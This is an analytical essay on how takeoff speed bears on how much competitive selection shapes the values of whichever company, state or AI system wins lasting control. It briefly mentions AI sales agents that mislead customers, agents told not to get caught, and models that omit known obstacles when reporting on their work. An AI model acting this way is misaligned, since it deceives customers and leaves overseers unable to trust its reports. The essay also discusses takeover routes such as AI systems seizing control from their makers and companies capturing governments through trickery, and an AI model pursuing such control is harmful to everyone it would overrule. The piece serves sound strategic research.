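# Takeoff speed and how many rounds of selection come before one AI power wins outright

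## The timing argument and the terms it uses

The timing argument concerns the values of a company, state or artificial intelligence (AI) system that might some day gain lasting control over all its rivals. Competition tends to favor those who do whatever winning takes. A company that spends part of its money on caution, or on things its founders think worthwhile, may lose ground to one that spends everything on growth. The winner may therefore have values that the competition has shaped, and no rival would remain to replace it with something better. According to the timing argument, this need not happen if the race ends soon enough, because competition will have had little chance to change anyone and the winner will want roughly what it wanted at the start.

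In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if they had been able to choose.

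### Selection and its three conditions

Natural selection is the standard account of how competition changes a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Hendrycks (2023) applied to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Members of the population must differ in some trait (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance, or "retention" in Hendrycks's wording), and some variants must spread faster than others (unequal success). Genes appear neither in these conditions nor in the Price equation, the general formula for how a trait's frequency changes over time, and Hendrycks concludes that selection can work on web browsers, ideas and AI systems as well as on animals.

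Suppose ten companies sell AI sales agents, and a few of these agents will mislead a customer to close a deal. The misleading agents sell more. If the companies build next year's agents from this year's best sellers, or copy a rival's, more of next year's agents will mislead. The share of misleading agents would not grow if all the agents behaved alike, if misleading customers didn't increase sales, or if companies built each year's agents without regard to what had sold before.

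A round of selection is one cycle in which variants differ in success, the successful gain share, and their traits carry over. A lineage is a line of descent along which traits can pass, such as successive models from one developer. Transmission, which biologists call heritability, is how closely a successor resembles its predecessor in the trait at issue. Hendrycks thinks AI meets the inheritance condition easily. Developers modify old models to make new ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

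*The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, reports that optimists about AI reject the comparison with living things. Alien life would plausibly share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance, because ruthless selection made it, but the optimists hold that the analogy doesn't extend to machines that people build. Their argument concerns where AI starts. It gives less comfort about what happens once many AI systems compete, because later rounds of selection could wear away a benign start.

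### One power, several powers, and the step between them

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) called the winner-keeps-everything outcome a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. That power can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and thought it might then last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

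Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, gives his ranges for its length: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. The guide also gives his formula, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. A takeoff is fast when effort rises steeply, perhaps because the AI has begun to improve itself, and recalcitrance does not rise with it.

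Takeoff speed matters because it affects whether a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to take lasting control against all rivals. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a sceptical commentary on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains his argument that if takeoff lasts only days or hours, existing institutions and technologies have effectively no time to check the leading system. Bostrom had already written in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies its security depends on.

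A slow takeoff makes a multipolar period more likely, meaning one in which several powers compete and none can overrule the others. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give two reasons. Commercial developers would probably license out copies of their system, and competitors would have time to catch up with their own. They leave open whether a multipolar period would be good overall, but they expect it to stay closer to the existing balance of power, at least for a while.

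A contender is an AI system, company or state with a real chance of winning the race. Race length is the time from the start of serious competition to a decisive strategic advantage. The race may begin well before takeoff, since companies and states can compete over AI long before any system reaches human level.

### Bostrom's case that only a singleton can control evolution

Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a singleton could steer evolution away from a bad course. He imagines a future full of uploads, human minds scanned and run on computers, which can copy themselves almost instantly. Some still spend time and resources on humour, love, art and play; Bostrom calls these eudaemonic agents. Others give all that up to work and copy themselves, or hand one mental function after another to specialised modules because it is cheaper, until perhaps nothing conscious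 remains. These other agents grow faster, and they might seize what the eudaemonic agents own. Even if they never do, and the eudaemonic agents survive in undiminished numbers, the eudaemonic agents' share of the world's wealth keeps falling.

Bostrom rejects trying to prevent such single-minded agents from arising as a main strategy, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and forgo leisure for an edge, and because growth and learning can change an agent even when copying is perfect. The remaining option is to change what competition rewards, for example through taxes or laws. A local power such as a state can make these rules for its own territory, but unless they happen to maximise its output, they slow its growth and rivals without them outgrow it. Selection, in Bostrom's phrase, "would simply reemerge at a higher level", among states instead of individuals. The state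 eventually dwindles, disappears or repeals the rules, and its leaders may repeal them early if they foresee this. A singleton can keep such rules because it has no outside competitor.

Suppose two powers start at equal size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 8 per cent because it spends the difference on things it values. After fifty years the faster grower is two and a half times as large. If each year's growth took only a week, that gap would open in under a year. This is why Bostrom warns that the "long run" in which values lose out may be quite short among uploads.

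He claims no strong reason for or against the view that unguided competition leads somewhere terrible, and he grants that a singleton could bring its own dangers, such as permanent global oppression. The essay *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) adds a doubt from biology. Plankton are enormously varied, even though they compete harshly in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, where one might expect a single super-plankton to have killed off the rest. The example is evidence against a uniform outcome, and so against the more extreme forms of the worry. It offers less reassurance to anyone attached to a particular value, since variety does not guarantee that this value will survive, and the essay concedes that nobody expects plankton to have values.

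### What the case leaves out

A singleton could protect what its members value, but it would most likely emerge from the competition it would end. If selection has acted on the contenders for long enough, the power that finally gains control of evolution may no longer care about art, play or anything else that growth did not require, even though it could protect them.

Bostrom comes close to this problem when he considers a general war over resources. He doubts that the less efficient eudaemonic agents must die out. Agents of both kinds would form shifting alliances and coalitions would bargain for support, so some eudaemonic agents might get a good deal from the coalition that eventually wins. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those agents would stay safe, and the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton. He therefore allows that humane values can survive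 the contest, at least among some members of the winning side. He does not ask how much the contest would have changed the winners by the time it ended.

Assadi does raise that question, and his answer is bleaker. Competition may directly change what the competitors value. If it does, then even if there is a later chance to stop competing and choose the future deliberately, the people or machines choosing will no longer be the ones who entered the competition, or at least will no longer want the same things.

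### The premises

Everything now depends on how much selection takes place before the end, and this is where takeoff speed comes in. No single text appears to state the timing argument from beginning to end. Its parts lie in different works, and someone who wanted to defend it would have to put them together roughly like this:

1. Selection changes values only through rounds, in which some contenders gain on others and the traits of the successful carry over.
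2. Rounds take time.
3. A fast takeoff that comes early leaves little time between the start of serious competition and a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Therefore only a few rounds take place before one contender wins.
5. Therefore the winner's values stay close to their starting point.

The claim that rounds take time needs the most care. Hendrycks writes that what matters for selection is "not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass", and he expects AI generations to become extremely short, with several fitting into minutes. A fast takeoff shortens the race, but its cause may also shorten the rounds. If development speeds up tenfold and both the race and each round take a tenth of the time, the number of rounds stays the same. A fast takeoff reduces the number of rounds only if it shortens the race by a larger factor than it shortens each round.

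Some historical evidence supports the idea that speed can protect values from selection, though by a different route from the one in the timing argument. A trait needs time to spread through a whole population, a process biologists call a selective sweep. Assadi suggests that technology in recent history has changed too fast for this. Before the institutions best suited to one level of technology could take over everywhere, the next level had arrived and other institutions suited it better. He also notes that many countries today keep practices that look like a competitive handicap, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power. On this account, such practices survive because the traits that selection favors keep changing. The timing argument relies instead on the race being over, and Assadi expects selection to catch up if technological change ever slows.

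Another objection to the premise that selection works only through rounds is that a company can change its ways within a round, by watching a rival or by thinking ahead. The conclusion is also only about how far the winner's values move, and values that hardly move will still be bad if they started out bad. Hendrycks's paper includes an optimistic scenario in which a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence, sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals and so dominates the field. Most of the world's advanced AI then reflects the intentions of OpenMind's researchers, which is close to what the timing argument predicts for an early winner. The story ends well because the researchers are trustworthy and resist the corruption of power, and Hendrycks considers this scenario highly improbable.

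### Fast is not the same as early

Discussions of takeoff often conflate two features of the quick-victory scenario. "Fast" means that little time passes between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, while "early" means that little competition came before the takeoff. Hendrycks notes that the familiar picture of a single, nearly all-powerful AI escaping from a laboratory tends to assume both that takeoff happens almost overnight and that no other AI agents had proliferated beforehand.

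The timing argument depends on a takeoff that is both fast and early, and either can occur without the other. If dozens of companies spent thirty years selling AI agents, copying one another's successes and going bankrupt in large numbers, and one system then leapt ahead of everything else in a week, the takeoff would be fast, but that system would descend from thirty years of commercial survivors. A secret state project with no rival near it might instead need ten years to get from human-level AI to something far stronger. Competition would hardly have shaped its system at the outset, but ten years would give rivals a good chance to appear. Hendrycks expects the takeoff to be neither fast nor early. He thinks it more reasonable to suppose that AI agents will spread gradually and become competent at one task after another, as they were already starting to do when he wrote.

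### One contest instead of many

The main objection to the timing argument is that selection could matter a great deal even though there may be few rounds. One-shot selection is a single contest that leaves one winner. If everything is at stake in that contest, a contender willing to lie, steal or skip every safety test might have a far better chance than its scrupulous rivals, so one round could have as much effect as many rounds of weaker selection.

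Log-odds make the comparison exact. The odds between two types are the ratio of their shares, or of their chances, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Equal steps of selection add equal amounts to the log-odds. In the example of the two powers, the odds rise from even to about 2.5 to 1 over fifty years, so the log-odds rise from 0 to about 0.92, in yearly steps of about 0.018. If the fifty years were replaced by one decisive struggle that the less scrupulous power wins five times out of seven, the odds would again be 2.5 to 1, and selection would have gone just as far in a single step. The two cases are equivalent for the question of whose values are likely to govern the future, although fifty years of growth produce a lopsided division of the world, while the struggle produces one owner of everything, whose identity is partly a matter of luck.

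Inheritance is also unusual in such a contest because no new generation of competitors follows. The winner's values only need to persist after its victory, either in the winner itself or in the successors it makes. A singleton that can suppress every challenge is well placed to ensure that they persist.

### Who carries the values

"The winner's values" is an imprecise phrase, because a contender in this race is usually made up of people, machines and rules. The AI system, the organisation that builds or runs it, and the organisation's leaders can each have values.

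These carriers pass on their values in different ways. An AI system can make exact copies of itself. Assadi points out that AI need not age or die, that error correction could preserve its goals indefinitely, and that people might reset a system whose goals had drifted. Human leaders die, and their successors often disagree with them, which Assadi counts among the main reasons the values of societies change. An organisation is between the two, because its rules and incentives can outlast everyone who wrote them, but it takes on new staff and imitates competitors that do better.

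Selection can therefore change one carrier without changing another. After five years of racing, a company's founders may hold the same convictions while its models have become steadily more manipulative, because the manipulative ones sold. A board may also dismiss a cautious chief executive without changing the models. A company might release many generations of models in five years under the same leadership, so the same race can involve many rounds of selection for one carrier and few for another.

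If the leaders still command their AI when the race is over, their values will matter most. But Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand AI more and more decisions, with careful checks at first and, after months or years without a visible mistake, with hardly any. Leaders could then finish the race with their values unchanged and find that the AI systems now make the decisions.

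## How long the race lasts before one side can win outright

The length of the race depends on when serious competition began, how quickly AI improves, how large a lead the front-runner can hold, and how large a lead it would need to take lasting control. Forecasters have estimated the speed of improvement, and there are some measurements of current leads. Nobody has measured the lead that control would require, so every figure for race length is partly guesswork.

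### Forecasts of the length of takeoff

Bostrom's ranges for takeoff run from minutes to centuries. Recent forecasts mostly centre on his middle range of months or years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives detailed forecasts of when AI will reach a series of milestones. These include the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and, later, top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human scientists in every domain.

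Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports the model's published forecasts for the time between those two milestones. Depending on the forecast, the median is between 9 and 18 months, and the 90th percentile, which the actual time has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, is between 3.6 and 15.5 years. The forecasts therefore leave room for a takeoff of a decade or more.

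The stretch differs slightly from Bostrom's takeoff. It may begin before human level, because an AI that can do all coding may still be worse than people at other work. It also ends before superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project treats as a separate milestone and defines as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An older estimate used different endpoints and gave a somewhat longer time. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all human jobs. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

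None of these estimates has much of a track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that influential forecasting models lack independent validation and that too few forecasts have resolved to show which forecasters deserve trust. Language models largely drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction.

### How a lead becomes decisive

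A lead of a given length represents more progress when everyone is moving faster. Suppose the front-runner is L months ahead, meaning that its closest rival will need L months to reach the point where the front-runner stands now. If AI progress runs m times as fast as it does today, the gap is m × L months of progress at today's pace. For example, a 4-month lead at ten times today's speed equals 40 months of progress at today's pace.

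This product is exact only if the speed has been steady for the past L months. Otherwise the gap equals L times the average speed over that time. If progress accelerated evenly from today's pace to ten times that pace during the four months, the average would be 5.5 times today's pace and the gap would be 22 months.

The race ends when the front-runner's capabilities are far enough ahead of its rivals' to give it control. This can happen because its lead in time grows. A lead that stays the same length could also become decisive if progress speeds up, because each month of lead would then amount to a larger gap in capability.

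### The leads that exist now

The research organisation Epoch AI measures leads between AI models with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

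The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

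In a separate comparison of countries, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The comparison covers models through December 2025.

Both figures measure gaps between groups, but a contender that wants control needs a large enough lead over its strongest rival. If the contenders are companies, that lead may be tiny. In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a model within the same two weeks, and the three models scored within a point and a half of one another on the index. The margins of error are several points wide, so the index doesn't show which company was ahead. If the contenders are states, the American companies might count as one side, and seven months is the more relevant figure. That figure would still overstate the lead of a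 government that didn't control its own companies.

### Kokotajlo's case that a slow takeoff can produce one winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued against the common view that a slow takeoff prevents a decisive strategic advantage by giving rivals time to catch up. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the transition would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

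Kokotajlo first used military history to estimate the lead that control requires. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had at least a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 30 years earlier, which is about the chance a chess player has against an opponent rated 400 points lower. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a lead of 30 years was enough during the Industrial Revolution, then 3 years should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and 0.3 years when it is a hundred times as fast.

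Critics had told Kokotajlo that to pull far ahead, one project would have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He replied with a simple model in which each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries. The leader can use everything that others publish as well as its own secrets, so it can stay ahead of every rival even though the rivals together discover more.

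The leader would have to keep its secrets long enough to win outright. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research sped up greatly, because people and institutions would still work at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project. He also thought investors or governments would support a leading project for about five years without demanding that it sell what it had discovered.

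The table applies the calculation to several leads, assuming that each one stays the same length as progress speeds up.

| Lead | Worth at 10 times the speed | Worth at 30 times | Worth at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (closed over open-weight models) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| 6 months (Kokotajlo's scenario) | 5 years | 15 years | 50 years |
| 7 months (US over Chinese models) | 5.8 years | 17.5 years | 58 years |
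| 3 years (Kokotajlo's larger lead) | 30 years | 90 years | 300 years |

If a lead must be worth 30 years to be decisive, today's leads become decisive only in the upper part of Christiano's range. A 7-month lead would require a speedup of about 51 times, and a 4-month lead would require 90 times. The comparison is rough because the leads are based on AI benchmark scores, while the threshold is based on ships and aircraft.

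Kokotajlo's scenario contains a slip that makes a single winner look more likely. He supposes the lead shrinks to six months and equates that with 15 to 150 years of ordinary progress, which would require a speedup of 30 to 300 times. At the speeds he had assumed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well below his threshold.

### The mistake he found later

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two projects accelerate at the same rate, but one started later. If each relies only on its own discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If discoveries that everyone can use provide 90 per cent of the acceleration, the lead in ideas hardly grows, and the lead in time shrinks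 as both projects speed up.

The same correction applies to the product m × L. Suppose rivals get public discoveries at once and repeat the leader's private ones four months later, while progress runs at ten times today's speed. If all the leader's progress comes from private discoveries, its lead equals 40 months of progress at today's speed. The lead falls to 12 months if 30 per cent does, and to 4 months if 10 per cent does. At the new speed, a rival would cover those 4 months in about 12 days. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only to the extent that it comes from discoveries the leader keeps private.

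Kokotajlo concluded in his review that a leader producing only a small part of overall progress would find it almost as hard to keep a 3-year lead through a slow takeoff as to turn a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to win outright.

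He also questioned what "enough" means. A company doesn't have to defeat a state in war if it can gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and trickery. The AI systems the company built might already control it. Christiano had accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, and doubted only that smaller organisations such as companies could. If capturing a government is easier than defeating it, the required lead could be much smaller than 30 years and the race shorter.

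### Obstacles between the leader and control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give further reasons to doubt that control would go to the first developer of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field). Perhaps no single step in capability is decisive. If AI development passes through a long series of levels, a developer at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because each advance at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model.

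Theft could erase a lead more quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, whose top level would stop a determined effort by a powerful state. Such a state could steal the leading model's parameters, though it would also need the skill and hardware to run and improve the model. Frequent theft would keep the race going, but the leader might have time to win if thefts are too far apart. A rival that steals the latest model every six months cuts the lead to almost nothing each time, but if progress is ten times faster than today, the leader could make up to 60 months of progress at today's pace between two thefts.

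Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. A state that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to do so, which grows stronger as the leader approaches a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and others have proposed turning this threat into a system of deterrence in which no state dares to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a system would prolong the race by slowing development but would not stop development permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. They also think it would carry some risk of nuclear war.

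Nuclear weapons also raise the required lead, because a country far behind in AI can still destroy the leader's cities. The leader would have to neutralise those weapons before it could take control safely. Advanced AI might make this possible by finding submarines and warheads or by disabling their command systems. If it did, nuclear weapons would give less protection late in the race.

Better software can't speed up some kinds of work much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention slow progress in robotics, which limits how quickly a leader could mass-produce drones and other weapons. Experiments that need a material to age or a new machine to run for months are also hard to speed up. Suppose a weapons programme takes eight years of design and two years of building and testing, and AI makes only the design ten times faster. The programme then takes 2.8 years instead of ten, which is about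 3.6 times as fast. A 4-month lead would then equal about 14 months of work at the old pace, rather than the 40 months it would equal if AI made the whole programme ten times faster.

This objection is strongest against a conventional military victory. It matters less if the leader can win through persuasion, hacking or control of a government that already has an army.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a very rapid takeoff might leave no human group in control, because developers would be more likely to lose control of their AI. This is a serious objection for a government deciding whether to race. Losing control would change whose values the winner has, but it would not make the race longer, since an AI system that takes control from its makers has also won the race.

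These obstacles make a quick victory less likely, but they aren't enough to estimate how many years the race would last. Because of them, the race might also never produce a winner, with several powers still able to stop one another after takeoff ends.

### How far the racers choose the pace

Takeoff length depends on the technology and on how much computing power the competitors choose to put into research. Gan built an economic model of this choice in which three AI laboratories go from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

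Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Total computing power doubles every six months, and research becomes more productive as AI improves. If x is the share that goes to capability research, Gan's formula for the length of takeoff in months comes to roughly

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x)).

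Takeoff lasts 18 months at a share of 50 per cent. Halving the share to 25 per cent lengthens it only to about 22 months, because the slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage.

In the model, a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and each year of head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. But a catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all of them. Going slower usually reduces this danger because safety knowledge has more time to build up.

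A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but it keeps all the benefit of arriving sooner. It will accept a month's delay only if the delay lowers the total risk over the whole takeoff by about 0.083. Under a common rule chosen for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.0025, about a thirty-third as much, would be enough to justify the delay. Most of the difference arises because no laboratory's chance of winning the prize changes when all three slow down together.

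Gan's main cases are these:

| Case | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
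| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months in the first row is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then set the strength of the competition so that three racing laboratories would choose a 50 per cent share. The useful result is how much longer takeoff lasts when the rules change. The 69-month case is extreme, since it almost eliminates capability research, but even the rule that allows no more than a year's delay makes takeoff two-thirds longer.

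Gan found the same pattern after repeating the calculation for technologies that would take 9 or 36 months at a 50 per cent share, with the strength of the competition unchanged. Racing laboratories finished in about 7 and 39 months respectively, and coordinated ones in 63 and 84. The underlying speed of the technology therefore matters much more when laboratories race than when they agree on a pace.

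One cautious laboratory acting alone would slow the race only slightly. If it adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and by the formula they would finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 wouldn't slow the race in the model, because it concerns safety controls and sets no limit on speed.

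Publication has a stronger effect. In an idealised version of open source, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, and they all slow to the coordinated pace because none can get ahead. This would also remove the private discoveries that Kokotajlo's single winner depends on. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research secret, which restores part of the advantage of racing.

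In Gan's model, the race ends when one competitor reaches a certain level of AI capability, and the winner gains commercial leadership. That would not automatically give the winner control over everyone else. The model therefore shows that competitors can lengthen or shorten takeoff, but not how much longer the race for control might last.

### The years before takeoff

Forecasts of takeoff cover only the last part of the race, and when the race starts is open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many strong models were open-weight. That is a reasonable description of states, but companies were already competing for customers, and 2023 is a plausible starting point for them.

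The date takeoff begins is even less certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that changing one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter concerns whether the length of task AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project's forecast for full coding automation was already three to five years later than in its previous model.

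Suppose serious competition began at the start of 2023, takeoff lasts 18 months, and one side can win outright when it ends. If takeoff begins at the start of 2028, the race lasts six and a half years, five of them before takeoff. If it begins at the start of 2049, the race lasts 27 and a half years, 26 of them before takeoff. Shortening takeoff from 18 months to a week would cut the first race to about five years and the second to about 26.

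The length of the race in calendar time therefore depends far more on when takeoff begins than on how fast it is. The difference may be smaller if the race is measured in rounds of selection, because a month near the end of takeoff could contain as much development as several years before it.

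## What counts as a round, and how many fit into the race

A race of six and a half years could contain thousands of rounds of selection or barely one, depending on what is competing. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime, but that estimate applies to software. Companies and states change much more slowly.

Hendrycks uses "generation" loosely, so a developer who edits an existing system or imitates a rival's has produced a new generation, even though nothing has reproduced. One lineage can also change on several timescales at once. His example is web browsers, which get bug fixes weekly and larger redesigns yearly.

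### Counting the rounds

If every round takes the same time, the number of rounds N is the race length R divided by the round length r:

N = R / r

If rounds become shorter as the race goes on, one can divide the race into short intervals, divide each interval by the round length at that time, and add up the results:

N = Δt₁/r₁ + Δt₂/r₂ + Δt₃/r₃ + …

One version of the race starts at the beginning of 2023 and reaches an 18-month takeoff at the beginning of 2028. If a round takes seven weeks before takeoff and one week during it, about 37 rounds fit into the five years before takeoff and 78 into the takeoff itself. The last 18 months are less than a quarter of the race but contain two-thirds of its rounds. If rounds still took seven weeks during takeoff, only 11 would fit into those 18 months.

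A round can't be shorter than the time it takes to see whether a change worked. An engineer can change a sales agent's instructions in seconds, but if a typical sale takes a month, nobody will know for a month whether the change helped. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Those modifications would add variation, but they would count as rounds of selection only if something tested the new versions and kept the better ones at the same speed.

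### Five kinds of round

Rounds are shortest among AI agents. An agent consists of a model plus instructions, tools and often stored notes, and two agents with the same model can differ in everything else. Their constraints may differ too. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agents not to break the law and another telling its agents not to get caught. A company could run a hundred versions of an agent for a day, copy the best and delete the others. The copies are exact, so transmission is almost perfect. A round might last minutes if a computer can score the work, and days if customers have to respond.

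Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. But variety matters more here than numbers. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. If a billion agents were identical, selection would have no differences to act on.

Rounds among models take weeks to months. Developers vary the design, the training data and the rules about what a model should refuse to do, and carry much of this over to the next model. (Training also favors some behaviours over others within a single model, but that involves no succession of models.) In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's comparison of the two models it released in November 2026 with their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new models performed similarly on most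 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is evidence of inheritance with some variation, but it would be evidence of selection only if OpenAI or its customers had preferred models that left out these obstacles.

Old models also stay in use after better ones appear. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 until at least a year after its release. Anthropic could move on to a successor long before then, so a model may stop having descendants while people still use it.

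Companies compete for money and computing power over months or years. Their strategies vary, for example in how much they spend on research, sales or safety. When investors back a company, it can apply the same strategy on a larger scale. A project that loses its computing power may have to close even if its parent company survives.

These decisions can quickly change how AI companies rank because so much of the world's AI hardware is new. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that rate holds and old chips remain in use, the latest year's additions will make up about 60 per cent of all capacity. A company that received no new chips for a year would lose about 60 per cent of its share.

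Companies usually take years to die and be replaced. They differ in their ownership, rules and habits, which can spread when other companies imitate them or when employees leave to found new ones. A purchase can remove a contender without ending everything it built. In October 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #190*, Nvidia was about to buy the AI laboratory Reflection. Such a buyer can keep or discard the laboratory's staff and models.

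A company can also outlive its product by adopting a competitor's technology. According to Hendrycks's history of browsers, Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and switched to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Internet Explorer died out in the competition between browsers, but Microsoft remained in the competition between companies.

Changes of government are slower still in many countries. Elections often come every four or five years, and an unelected leadership may last for decades. Parties and leaders differ in what they want from AI, and each new government inherits the laws, civil service and armed forces of the last. The losers leave office but can usually run again, and the state itself continues. If voters choose a government for its policies on housing and taxes, the election may change the state's AI policy without selecting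 for anything that helps the state win the race.

### How often the lead has changed

No one has directly counted any of these rounds, but Epoch AI has measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. Those 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for much longer than three months.

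The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the shorter leads as a sign of fiercer competition. They may be, but a new leading model sometimes comes from the same company as the previous one. So the table groups the leaders by company, using the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Company in the lead | From | Days in the lead | Its leading models in that time |
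|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
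| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | (lead continued) | Claude Fable 5 |

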